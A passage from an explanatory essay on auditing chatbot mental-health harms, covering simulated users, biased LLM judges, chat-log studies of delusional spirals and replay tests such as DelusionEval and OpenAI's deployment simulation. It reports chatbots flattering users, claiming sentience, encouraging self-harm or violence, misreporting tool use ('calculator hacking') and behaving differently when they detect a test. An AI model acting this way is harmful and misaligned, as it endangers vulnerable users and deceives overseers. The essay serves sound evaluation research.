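The errors are also larger for some groups than others. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent's success with simulated users averaged 50 per cent. With human users, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time for American speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. The simulated average was therefore roughly right for SAE speakers but far too high for AAVE speakers. The gap between simulated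 and human success, averaged across levels of difficulty, was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Part of both gaps is probably an artefact of sorting the tasks by five simulated runs, since an agent that failed a task in all five might succeed on a sixth. That can't explain the difference between the groups, because both worked on the same pool of tasks.

### When one model family plays several parts

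A user and a target from the same model family may share habits of phrasing, which would make the user's messages unusually easy for the target to interpret. A judge from that family may also score the target's style more highly. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents, measured the combined effect by having Claude, Gemini or GPT play both user and judge. Claude Opus 4.6 came first each time, but second place changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 5.3 points when Claude played both roles, and lost to it by 13.2 when GPT-5.4 did. Favouritism doesn't fully explain the bias, because Gemini's score fell slightly more than its rivals' when a Gemini model replaced Claude in both roles. Since the user and the judge changed together, the test can't show which of them mattered.

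In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical conversations, and as a group they ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did, although Claude Opus was harsher on its own. One remedy is to take the simulated user, the target and the judge from different model families. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) states this as a rule, but in its main experiment Gemini 3.1 Pro is both user and judge, and the 17 models tested include Gemini models. Because there are few leading developers, rotating the families and reporting every combination may be more practical.

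### When the user's words affect the score

A judge that reads the whole exchange may also rate a reply as more harmful because the user's message is disturbing. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that one judge gave higher harm scores to irrelevant replies, and to replies that only repeated the user's harmful request, than to some replies that were actually harmful. This kind of error could distort any experiment that rewrites the user's message, including the one by Weilnhammer and colleagues, because a calmer message could lower the harm score even if the chatbot gave the same reply. The auditor would then mistake the judge's error for the user's influence on the chatbot.

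As a precaution, auditors can score the user and the model separately. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses one prompt to rate the user's intent and another to rate the safety of the reply, and Kirk and colleagues also scored user and model turns in separate passes. The judge still needs to see the user's message for context when it rates the reply. To test whether that message is influencing the rating, an auditor can attach the same reply, one that is safe in either case, such as advice to call a doctor, to both a calm message and a disturbing one and check whether the score changes.

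### Correcting the judge

Even an unbiased judge makes mistakes, and they matter most when harm is rare. Suppose that one chatbot gives harmful replies 2 per cent of the time and another 4 per cent. The judge catches 80 per cent of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It reports

- 0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5% for the first chatbot
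- 0.80 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8.0% for the second

The second chatbot is twice as harmful, but its reported rate is less than a quarter higher, because most of the flagged replies are harmless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction, which reverses this arithmetic:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

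For the first chatbot, that is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2 per cent, and for the second, (8 − 5) / 75 = 4 per cent.

The correction needs replies that people have labelled, and small errors in the false-positive rate change its results a lot. If the auditor thought that rate was 6 per cent, the corrected figures would be about 0.7 and 2.7 per cent, and the second chatbot would look about four times as harmful as the first. Estimating a 5 per cent rate to within half a point takes about 7,300 labelled harmless replies. Estimating the sensitivity takes labelled harmful replies, which are scarce. At a true rate of 2 per cent, a random sample of 5,000 replies would contain only about 100. People also have to agree on what counts as harmful, and the doctors who checked SIM-VAIL's scores often disagreed about this.

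The auditor can't assume that the judge errs equally often on every chatbot, either. If the judge wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the second chatbot's harmless replies, perhaps because they sounded more professional, it would report 6.1 per cent, and the more harmful chatbot would look safer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises auditors to justify using one set of labelled replies for several models, and warns that when models score nearly the same, even a modest remaining bias can rank the wrong one higher.

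### The case for simulation

Researchers can't ethically assign people in a manic episode to a chatbot that might make it worse, but they can run that conversation hundreds of times with a simulated user. The chatbot's replies are still real, so if it helps a plausible simulated patient to stop taking medication, the provider has found a fault worth fixing, even without knowing how often such patients write in.

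Comparisons can also be more accurate than absolute rates, because some errors cancel. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models imitate survey respondents in 12 countries. All six shared 58 per cent of the variance in their errors, so agreement among simulators does not rule out a shared error. Of that shared part, 65 per cent was the same in every country and disappeared when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's results from another's. Errors that differed between countries remained, so the average error fell only from about 20 percentage points to 17. Of the comparisons that the data could settle, 63.7 per cent were still wrong by more than ten points.

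Subtracting one chatbot's result from another's removes a simulator's error only if the error is the same for both, and a simulator's errors may be largest where users struggle most. *AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated and real users of a search system. On an easier set of searches, the simulators showed no detectable bias. On a harder set, a standard simulator estimated the system's effectiveness at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for real users. If a cautious chatbot's users are easy to simulate and an agreeable chatbot's users are not, the subtraction won't remove the error.

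Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare systems broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This works for airline bookings, but auditors can't stage delusions or suicidal crises with real people, so they have to look for the human comparison in conversations that people have already had.

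## Can chat logs show who influenced whom?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some joined through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel a chatbot has harmed them. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusions. Where a log identified the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

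After reading the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to have feelings. A Gemini model scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and the researchers counted the high scores. By this measure, the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages. They attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent. Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5 per cent of their messages.

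The chatbots often handled crises badly. Users sent 69 messages about wanting to kill or harm themselves. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4 per cent of these messages, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9 per cent. They discouraged violence after 16.7 per cent of the 82 messages about violence towards others, and encouraged or facilitated it after 33.3 per cent. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first, and then seek retribution if he still wanted it.

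The figures for the replies are less reliable than those for the users' messages. Two researchers checked every user message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, but the team checked only a sample of the replies. In that sample, Gemini had flagged ten replies as facilitating violence and ten as facilitating self-harm, and most raters agreed with the label for only three in each group. Replies to openly violent messages may be easier to label correctly, but the study reports no separate check of them. Only two of the 19 people sent more than four messages about violence, and one person's chats made up 31 per cent of the collection.

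### Why co-occurrence can't show who led

Moore and colleagues also measured which codes tended to appear close together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But romantic messages come in clusters, and clustering alone produces high ratios, so these ratios don't show that users prompted the chatbot's romantic messages.

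Suppose that a tenth of all messages belong to romantic role-plays, in which each side declares love in half of its messages, regardless of what the other has just written. Nobody declares love anywhere else. The chatbot then declares love in 5 per cent of its messages overall, but in 50 per cent of its replies to a user's declaration. The ratio between these rates is ten, even though neither side's declarations affect the other's.

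The results on conversation length have a similar problem. Romantic messages from either side predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. A conversation with twice as many messages left at its halfway point is twice as long overall, so the result shows that romantic messages tend to appear in long conversations. Romance might have prolonged these conversations or developed because they were already long.

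Knowing who raised a subject first doesn't help much in working out who influenced whom. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people with such experiences, many of whom said they had started with practical tasks and drifted into something else. One participant was writing a screenplay with a chatbot, grew attached to a character and asked the chatbot to play that character. The participant developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it produced love letters. It isn't obvious whether the user led by asking for the role-play or the chatbot led by writing the letters.

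### Four pathways of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of messages to study influence over time. They classified each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' did. They then estimated how strongly earlier delusional messages predicted later ones along four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to itself.

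The model predicts the log-odds that a message is delusional, which is the logarithm of the probability that it is divided by the probability that it isn't. For a user's message,

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is that person's baseline, z₁ is what remains of the influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is what remains of the influence of the user's own. Each β converts the remaining influence into log-odds. A second equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's messages.

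Each z grows with new delusional messages and decays at every turn of the speaker being influenced:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here, u is the number of delusional messages that have arrived along that pathway since the speaker's previous turn. Influence decays faster when λ is larger, with a half-life of ln 2 / λ turns. All influence resets to zero when a new conversation begins.

| Pathway | β | λ | Half-life (turns) | Effect of one message on the next turn (β × e^(−λ)) | Average influence in the logs |
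|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| User to itself | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The 5.68 overstates users' influence on the chatbot's next reply, because the effect decays once before that reply. It is more than four times the chatbot's figure, but the effects on the next turn are 1.25 for users and 0.53 for chatbots. With the average baselines and no other recent delusions, one delusional message from the user raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7 to 21 per cent, while one from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5 to 8 per cent.

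The user's influence is stronger at first but fades faster. The two are equal after n turns when

5.68 × e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86n)

n = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

On the second turn the user's influence is still slightly larger (0.28 against 0.22), and on the third the chatbot's is slightly larger (0.09 against 0.06). Mehta and colleagues conclude that people have strong, brief effects on chatbots, while chatbots have longer-lasting effects on people. That describes the curves fairly, but both effects are small by the time the curves cross, since an effect of 0.09 raises the odds by only about a tenth.

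One delusional message from the user contributes a total of 1.61 to the chatbot's log-odds of sending delusional messages over all later turns, and one from the chatbot contributes 0.92 to the user's. But the average influence in the logs is greater from chatbot to user, largely because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages (59,822 against 27,677). The uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap widely.

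The clearest result is that the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, this influence multiplied the odds of a delusion by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. This fits the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, in which GPT-4o behaved worse when given a long delusional history, although that history also contained the user's messages. If the result is right, auditors should test whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids giving one.

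To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot-to-user pathway from their model and fitted it again. The fit worsened far more than chance would explain (χ² = 2988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom). They take this as support for a feedback loop in which users and chatbots amplify each other's delusions.

### Prediction is not influence

This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series of events Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the remaining information provides. Elvira (2026) points out in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* that, despite the name, this shows only that one series helps predict the other, not that it causes the other. In his example, breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure. An analyst who measures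 only heart rate and blood pressure may conclude that one drives the other, even though changing either would not affect the other.

In the chat logs, a worsening illness, a run of sleepless nights or a topic that lasts for fifty messages could have the same role as breathing. Suppose that each message from either side has a 60 per cent chance of being delusional during a spell of illness and a 5 per cent chance at other times. The spells are long and contain half of all messages. The chatbot's replies reflect the user's state but have no effect on it. When the user's last message was not delusional, the next one will be delusional 51 per cent of the time if the chatbot's reply in between was delusional, and 13 per cent of the time if it was not. The reply predicts what the user writes next because it is further evidence of the user's state.

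Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes could mislead them, but their test can't rule out a cause that changes during a conversation, such as illness or topic. The model they rejected had no chatbot-to-user influence, but it also had no changing cause of this kind. Each person had one fixed baseline, and only earlier delusional messages could move the log-odds away from it. A better test would compare the feedback model with one in which a hidden state rises and falls and affects both the user and the chatbot.

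Apparent influence in both directions doesn't prove that the user and the model influenced each other, either. According to *Causality Networks* (2014), an unobserved common cause is more likely to look like two-way influence than one-way influence. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) therefore advises analysts to exclude two-way results, even though this means missing some real effects. That rule doesn't help here because it would also exclude every genuine feedback loop.

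Labelling errors can also make influence appear where there is none. If Gemini misses a delusional message from the user but catches the reply that echoes it, the delusion will seem to have started with the reply. Human raters agreed with 67 per cent of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional, and Gemini caught 80 per cent of the messages that the raters considered delusional. Moore and colleagues report the same figures for this code, based on only 20 messages, so the true error rates could be quite different. The model nevertheless assumes that every label is correct.

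Gemini was also given the three preceding messages when it labelled each message. It was instructed to use them only to clarify the meaning, but it could still label a user's "go on" as delusional just because the chatbot's previous reply was delusional. Some of the apparent influence between user and chatbot may therefore come from the labelling.

Chat logs don't record all the influence. ChatGPT users can regenerate a reply they dislike, or edit their own message and try again, which splits the conversation into branches. Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch to analyze. If someone regenerated a cautious reply until a more exciting one appeared, the chosen branch may contain only the exciting one, and the chatbot will seem to have steered the conversation even though the user selected that reply. Influence can also pass between conversations that the model treats as separate. One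 participant pasted a message describing the chatbot's mystical personality into one new chat after another.

Finally, all 19 people are in the sample because something went wrong. Anyone whose chatbot talked them out of a delusion had little reason to join a study of chatbot harms, and the researchers excluded logs without delusions. A strong feedback loop may also make a person more likely to end up in such a sample, so the estimates can't show how strongly chatbots influence most users, or even most users with delusions.

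### Would the delusion have come anyway?

Even if the chatbots influenced what these people wrote, they may not have caused the illness. The labels record the content of messages, not how firmly someone held a belief or how much distress it caused. Technology may shape the content of delusions without causing them. For example, a person who was already becoming psychotic might have adopted the chatbot's talk of awakening and emergence.

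The account has a long history. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 description of an imaginary "influencing machine" that a patient believed was connected to the bed by invisible wires. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions, but accept that sycophantic chatbots may reinforce psychotic thinking. Pierre and colleagues raise the possibility that some reports of AI-associated psychosis reflect little more than a new technology's place in the culture, and that the media coverage is a moral panic. They don't adopt this explanation for Ms. A's first episode, because the chatbot was not a passive object of her delusions the way a television or radio often is.

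Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) develop that contrast in *Characterizing the spiral*. A chatbot mirrors the user's language, produces endless personal material and tends to agree, so it may help construct a delusion. They offer this as a framework for research. It gives a plausible reason why chatbots could be worse than television, but it doesn't show that a particular person would have stayed well without the chatbot.

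A larger set of reports doesn't settle the question. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project had collected from users, relatives and friends. Only 5.9 per cent mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder and 32.4 per cent any earlier mental illness, while 44.9 per cent suggested that a new illness had appeared. These figures are only weak evidence against the rival account, because the form for relatives and others didn't ask about earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Such a diagnosis was reported in 8.9 per cent of their accounts, compared with 54.7 per cent of those from users. Nor does a new illness show that the chatbot caused it, since people also have first psychotic episodes without using one.

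The dates are more suggestive. In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm usually began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats. Morrin and colleagues note that the cluster of dates may only reflect growing use. The survey also opened in August 2025, when the events of that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

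If the rival account is right, the person would have become just as ill at about the same time using a different chatbot or none, though the delusions might have been about something else. The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to chatbots that might make them delusional, but that would be unethical. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots on real conversations of this kind. This can show what another model would have replied, but not how the person would have reacted.

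Model updates offer one way around this. When a provider changes its chatbot for everyone on the same day, the date doesn't depend on any user's health. If delusional messages from existing users rose or fell abruptly that day, changes in their health would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would need data from many users, including some who never became delusional. Moore and colleagues had too little data to draw conclusions about differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

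Another way is to use the randomness in a chatbot's replies. The chatbot has no information about a user's illness beyond the conversation, its memory and its instructions. If two users were equally likely to receive a delusional reply and only one did, their illnesses can't explain which one it was. By comparing many such users, a provider could estimate how a delusional reply changes what people write next. To find out how likely a delusional reply had been, the provider would first have to regenerate the reply many times from the conversation up to that point, using the original model, memory and instructions. It would also have to count the replies that users discarded.

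Such a comparison would still measure messages, and the dispute is about illness. Medical records could help connect the two. UCSF and Stanford University have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with their mental-health history and treatment records. If a patient had stopped sleeping and become paranoid before the first delusional reply, the chatbot could not have started the episode but might have made it worse. If the symptoms appeared only after weeks of delusional replies, the rival account would be harder to defend for that patient, but an illness that began unnoticed could have produced the same sequence.

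## What does replaying real conversations show?

A chat log contains only one system's replies. A replay shows how other models reply to the same prefix (the log up to a chosen user message), so any difference between the replies comes from the models or from chance. Because a real person wrote the user messages, replays also avoid many of the doubts about simulated users. Developers often call the technique prefilling because the assistant's earlier replies are already filled in before the model responds.

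*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, replays conversations from 18 of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues had studied. The researchers cut each conversation into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest, they looked for windows in which the original chatbot had shown that behaviour unusually often. They favoured windows that made sense without the earlier conversation, then read the candidates and kept up to 50 per behaviour. This left 589 different windows.

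The model under test answers each user message in the window, but the prefix always comes from the original transcript. If the model challenges a delusion in its first reply, the next prefix contains the original chatbot's reply instead. GPT-5.1 then judges whether each reply shows the behaviour. In earlier checks, it agreed with the majority of human raters on about 80 per cent of labels.

| Percentage of replies that | Endorse a delusion | Claim or imply sentience | Express romantic interest | Discourage self-harm |
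|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

Newer and larger models weren't reliably safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B did well on the first three measures but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so an auditor who had measured only delusions and romance would have thought it one of the safest. The histories used for romance and for discouraging self-harm each came from only six people, so the results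 in these two columns could differ with other users.

GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent when the researchers added the 350 messages that came before each window. Part of the rise may reflect a different set of cases, because they could use only windows with 350 earlier messages, and those come from longer and perhaps more troubled conversations. An auditor can rule this out by scoring the same windows with every length of history.

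The researchers also estimated the effect of conversation length, adjusting for how often the assistant had already shown the behaviour. Each additional 100 messages was associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional behaviour and 4 points less discouragement of harm. By contrast, in the test by Nicholls and colleagues, the earlier GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more after a long delusional history.

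### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

GPT-4o wrote at least 64 per cent of the original replies in these histories. Another 26 per cent came from unidentified models, and most of the rest from versions of GPT-5. *DelusionEval* groups endorsing delusions with the related behaviours of claiming sentience, exaggerating the chatbot's abilities and talking about metaphysical themes. The original replies showed behaviours in this group 86.2 per cent of the time, but when the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same prefixes, it showed them only 50.3 per cent of the time.

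Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the histories. Replies chosen for being bad usually improve by chance on a second attempt, an effect called regression to the mean. For this reason, Weilnhammer and colleagues also regenerated the original replies in their rewriting experiment.

Suppose that a model has a 20 per cent chance of a delusional reply to half of all prefixes and an 80 per cent chance for the other half. An auditor collects only the prefixes that drew a delusional reply. Four-fifths of them will be of the riskier kind, so when the same model answers them again, its expected rate is

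0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

The rate has dropped from 100 to 68 per cent with no change in the model. *DelusionEval* selected whole windows instead of single replies, so its figures won't match this arithmetic exactly, but the bias is in the same direction. Labelling errors add to the bias. If the labelling model wrongly marks a reply as delusional, the window containing it is more likely to be selected, and the model may not make the same error on the new reply.

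The histories about discouraging harm offer a partial check for regression to the mean. For these, the researchers had looked for windows in which the original chatbot behaved well, so regression should make the rerun look worse. GPT-4o did discourage violence less often, in 7.2 per cent of its new replies compared with 19.1 per cent in the transcripts. But it discouraged self-harm slightly more often, in 30.0 per cent compared with 28.0 per cent, which regression would not predict, although the samples are small.

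*DelusionEval* also lists differences between the rerun and the original system as possible causes: missing system prompts, missing memory from other conversations and different model versions. The rerun used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the sycophantic update of April 2025. ChatGPT may also have remembered a user's supposed mission or the chatbot's adopted name from earlier chats, while the rerun model received at most 20 messages.

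A system prompt alone can make a large difference. Anthropic (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 treated opposing political requests equally well, and it scored 86.2 per cent through the API and 95.7 per cent on claude.ai, which adds a system prompt. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that changes to claude.ai's system prompt largely fixed the problem. Replaying such conversations without the prompt would make the product look more dangerous than it is. But an auditor can't assume that leaving out parts of a product always has this effect, because Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse through the API than on the website, while GPT-5 did slightly better through the API.

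OpenAI could find out how much of GPT-4o's improvement came from selection by rerunning the exact original version with each user's original instructions and memory. Any remaining gap would be due to selection or to errors in the labels. Outside researchers can't do this, but they can reduce the selection problem by choosing histories based on what the user wrote, regardless of how the chatbot replied.

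### Which baseline is fair?

How safe other models look depends on the baseline. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6 per cent of its replies, which is 70.6 percentage points below the original transcripts but only 34.7 points below the rerun GPT-4o. About half of the apparent improvement therefore also occurs when GPT-4o itself is rerun. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 64.1 per cent, looks 22 points safer than the transcripts but is 14 points worse than GPT-4o under the same conditions.

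The rerun is the better baseline because both models answer the same prefixes through the same kind of interface, but it is still unfair to GPT-4o. The researchers chose histories that had gone badly, mostly with GPT-4o, and another model may have trouble with different prefixes. In the invented example, the first model scored 68 per cent on the collected prefixes. A second model that is just as dangerous overall, but whose risky prefixes are unrelated to the first's, would score 50 per cent. This makes the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro more worrying, because it did worse than GPT-4o on histories that probably put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

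### Can a model recover from a bad start?

Difficult conversations are still useful for testing whether a model can correct a bad response partway through. In December 2025 Anthropic described replaying conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental-health struggles that users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them inappropriate, and the newer model read them as its own. Anthropic compares changing direction at that point to steering a ship that is already moving.

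Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single messages that involved clear risk, and Opus 4.5 to 98.6 per cent. When the models had to continue real conversations, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 91 per cent. A test of single messages would have missed nearly all of this difference between the models. As Anthropic notes, the replay measures recovery from an older model's mistakes, and a newer model that began the conversation itself might never have reached the same position. Anthropic also ran these tests without Claude's system prompt, so they don't measure how the models perform on claude.ai.

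A similar test of sycophancy gave worse results. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10 per cent of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. All three had scored far better than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy in conversations with a simulated user. Anthropic thinks the replay results reflect a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and says Haiku's pushback can feel excessive. But it had not limited the test to conversations with bad replies, so it is unclear how many needed correcting.

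Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used chats selected because earlier Claude models had been sycophantic in them. In chats about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The researchers had trained Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems to reduce sycophancy, but they caution that much else changes between generations, so the test can't show how much this training helped. If Opus 4.6 wrote the responses in many of the selected chats, the comparison also favours Opus 4.7, because those chats were chosen for Opus 4.6's failures. *DelusionEval* puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage for the same reason.

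### Replaying ordinary conversations

An auditor who picks conversations at random avoids the selection problem and can estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a study of this kind, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, they took random prefixes from conversations with the model then in use and had its successor write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use. After the successor's release, the researchers graded its real replies in the same way and compared the two rates of misbehaviour.

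They first tested whether replay could predict if a problem would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where its prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so could not reveal a change. With the smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

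Replay had more trouble beating a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat this forecast, but the GPT-5.4 results did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so "no change" was a good guess. Large changes matter most to a provider worried about a sudden deterioration, and replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

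The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given an estimate about three times too low. Replay was better at detecting that the behaviour existed. When the researchers applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to behave this way, their automated audit found the problem.

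To explain the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. The model and the kind of prefix matched real use, so any difference between the replayed and real rates had to come from the environment, such as the software that runs the model or the behaviour of its tools. They call this difference environment error. Prefix error is the difference between GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes and its rate on its own prefixes. Environment error accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that most of the environment error arose because the replays ran on different software than ChatGPT uses, a problem they say they have since fixed.

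Even when OpenAI reran its own model on a random sample of conversations, the rerun model sometimes behaved very differently from the deployed one. Selection therefore may not explain all of GPT-4o's improvement in *DelusionEval*.

### What can outside auditors do?

Few people outside OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat for three models were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

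Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that individual forecasts could miss by much more. Ninety-five per cent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were far larger for six categories related to agents' work, such as promising to do tasks in the background. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so the dataset is also a poor source for studying delusions that develop over weeks.

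Outside auditors usually can't read the reasoning a model writes before it replies, either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to know what the model was unsure about, the error roughly tripled. OpenAI also ran the models with their full deployed safeguards in these tests, so an auditor who uses the API might do worse.

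Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated audits, the two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.973). Petri tests for serious misbehaviour, such as deception and evading oversight, while most WildChat prompts are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failures may be driving both rankings, in which case their agreement would be little evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. A different judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

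### Does the model recognise a replay?

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, an audit will understate the system's contribution to harm. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. Replays should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because they use real conversations.

Williams and colleagues showed conversations to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real or a test. It classified 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from every kind of conventional test. They also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while replying, which mentioned being tested in 0.018 per cent of real conversations, 0.007 per cent of replays and 26.8 per cent of tests designed to tempt it into scheming.

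The figures don't rule out that the model suspects a test without saying so. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although the effect on its behaviour had so far been modest. A replay can also introduce clues that it is a test. To protect the participants in *DelusionEval*, software replaced names with invented ones, sometimes in odd places, so that one user looks forward to a family trip on "a Angela Crane cruise". A model might also notice that the assistant's earlier replies don't sound like its own.

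### How much of a change comes from the new model?

Replay can split a change in the rate of harm into two parts. In Williams and colleagues' notation, r(X→Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves when it answers prefixes from model Y's deployment. If X replaces Y, the total change is r(X→X) − r(Y→Y). Adding and subtracting r(X→Y) gives

r(X→X) − r(Y→Y) = [r(X→Y) − r(Y→Y)] + [r(X→X) − r(X→Y)]

Only the model changes in the first bracket, and only the prefixes change in the second. The table applies this to the move from GPT-5.2 (Y) to GPT-5.4 (X), with rates per 100,000 replies. It uses the measured production rates in place of r(Y→Y) and r(X→X).

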